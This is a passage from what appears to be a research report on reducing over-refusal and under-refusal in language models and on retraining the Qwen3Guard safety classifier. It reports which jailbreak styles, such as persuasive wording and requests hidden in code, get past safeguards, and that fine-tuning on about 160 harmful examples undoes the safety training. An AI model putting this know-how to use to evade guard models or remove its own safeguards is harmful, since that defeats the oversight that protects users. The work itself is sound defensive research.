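HARC reduced both errors, whereas plain fine-tuning on the same data reduced under-refusal but increased over-refusal. However, plain fine-tuning also lacked HARC's penalty for changing responses to benign requests, and that penalty alone could account for much of the difference in over-refusal. The main comparison does not include a version of HARC that keeps the penalty but drops the geometric losses, or a version that uses random directions in those losses.

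HARC's results on different attacks fit the distinction between harm that a model recognises and harm that it doesn't. In Llama, HARC reduced harmful answers to persuasively worded requests from 65.5% to 1.0%, but it reduced harmful answers to requests hidden in code only from 35.0% to 29.0%. The hidden states for the code requests looked much like those for benign ones, so there was little signal of harm to strengthen. The code attack's success rate fell more in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, from 68.8% to 24.2%.

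HARC is also easy to undo for anyone who can change the model's weights. Further fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to break it.

### Retraining a guard model

Karne used hidden states to find out why the guard model Qwen3Guard missed so many of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. He calculated the average difference between the guard's hidden states for indirect and blunt versions of the same requests, then added it to the states for other indirect requests. Adding half the difference raised the share the guard flagged from 26% to 91%, while a random change of the same size raised it only to 28%.

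A direction calculated from indirect and blunt versions of harmless requests raised the share to 70%. Bluntness itself therefore affected the guard's verdict, even though it is a poor indicator of whether a request is harmful.

Karne then trained the guard on 450 harmful requests and tested it on others. The table gives the results at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary prompts. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the guard catches.

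| Training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | False alarms, indirect harmless requests | False alarms, XSTest | Recall on 24 outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Original harmful wordings, ordinary prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Three harmful wordings, ordinary prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Three harmful and three harmless wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
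| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |

Training on three wordings of each harmful request almost eliminated the misses, but the guard began to flag harmless requests for being indirect. Adding indirect, direct and blunt versions of harmless requests largely fixed this, because the training data then included both harmful and harmless examples of every style.

#### Why the hard benign examples backfired

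XSTest's questions still caused many false alarms, so Karne added 1,350 benign requests from OR-Bench. This barely reduced the false alarms on XSTest, and recall on the outside benchmarks fell back to the original guard's level. On persuasively worded harmful requests, recall fell from 36% to 3.5%.

OR-Bench's requests tend to approach an alarming subject indirectly, as persuasive attacks do. All of them had the label "safe", so the guard learned to treat this style as a sign of safety. The indirect harmful requests already in the training data preserved recall on similar test requests but not on other kinds of indirect attack. When Karne added OR-Bench to the training data without any rewritten harmful requests, recall on the answered indirect requests fell to 4%.

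Benign examples selected for their similarity to harmful ones are likely to share a style with harmful requests, and training on them without their harmful counterparts can teach a model to ignore harm expressed in that style. Xue and colleagues and López-Ávila and colleagues both used benign requests with close harmful counterparts, which makes style a less useful shortcut for the model.

Karne's more successful remedy added three wordings of harmless requests that contain alarming words, and penalised the guard for changing its original scores on harmless text. This halved false alarms on XSTest to 4.8% and left recall on answered indirect requests at 88%. Recall on persuasive requests fell to 23%, still well above the original guard's 8%.

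Karne used hidden states to help explain the guard's errors, but he chose the training examples by their wording. The improvement therefore doesn't show that hidden-state similarity is a good way to select training examples.

### Why a training target can stop being a useful measure

A similarity score that predicts refusals in the original model can stop predicting them once training has changed the score directly. Suppose a model refuses any request whose hidden state has a first number above 2. A harmful request has the hidden state (4, 0) and a benign look-alike has (3, 0), so their cosine similarity is 1 and the model refuses both. Contrastive training could move the look-alike to (3, 4), which lowers the similarity to 0.6. The model would still refuse the look-alike, because its first number is still 3.

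Karne's retrained guards show that a direction can become less informative. In the guard trained on three harmful and three harmless wordings, a threshold on the harmfulness direction and the guard's own verdict each flagged 95% of the answered indirect requests. After training with the additional data and penalty, the verdict still flagged 95% but the threshold flagged only 69%, so more of the information behind the verdict lay outside that direction.

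Before HARC training, a high harm reading and a low refusal reading suggest that a model recognises harm but will answer anyway. HARC makes the harm and refusal directions more similar, so the two readings are less independent as evidence afterwards. If both rise on the training requests, the developer knows that the loss worked but still has to check the model's responses.

A score can also become less useful even when training doesn't change it. Suppose it identifies 160 of a model's 200 over-refusals, and training on the flagged requests fixes 150 of those. The score identifies only 10 of the 50 that remain, because training has removed most of the errors it could detect. The developer then needs a different way to find the other 40.

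### A procedure for using similarity in training

The following procedure would show whether hidden-state similarity improves training, and whether reducing one error has increased the other.

1. Measure both errors before training, with several responses to each request. Split the requests by topic and source, as in the prediction tests, but into three groups: one for selecting examples, one for tuning the settings and one for the final test.

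2. Select equally large training sets by hidden-state similarity, by similarity in an external text encoder and at random. Match each benign example with a harmful one in the same style, and include harmful requests that lie near benign ones. People should check the labels, because selection by similarity can concentrate mistakes. If 1.8% of 80,000 supposedly benign requests were harmful and all of them ranked in the top 5%, they would make up 36% of the selected requests. Training the model to answer those would directly teach it to under-refuse.

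3. Train from the same starting model with the same settings, and repeat each version at least three times with different random seeds. To test a weighting or projection method, also train with shuffled weights or with directions calculated from irrelevant examples.

4. Recalculate the centroids, directions and thresholds from the trained model's hidden states. Check whether the new scores still predict refusals within each group of requests, and include at least one score that was not part of the training loss.

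5. Test both errors on the final group, which should include ordinary requests, benign look-alikes, and harmful requests in direct and indirect wording. Hidden-state selection is worth the trouble only if it beats text-based selection by more than the variation between training runs. The training should also raise d′. If only c changes, the developer could probably have achieved the same result by changing the share of refusals in the training data.
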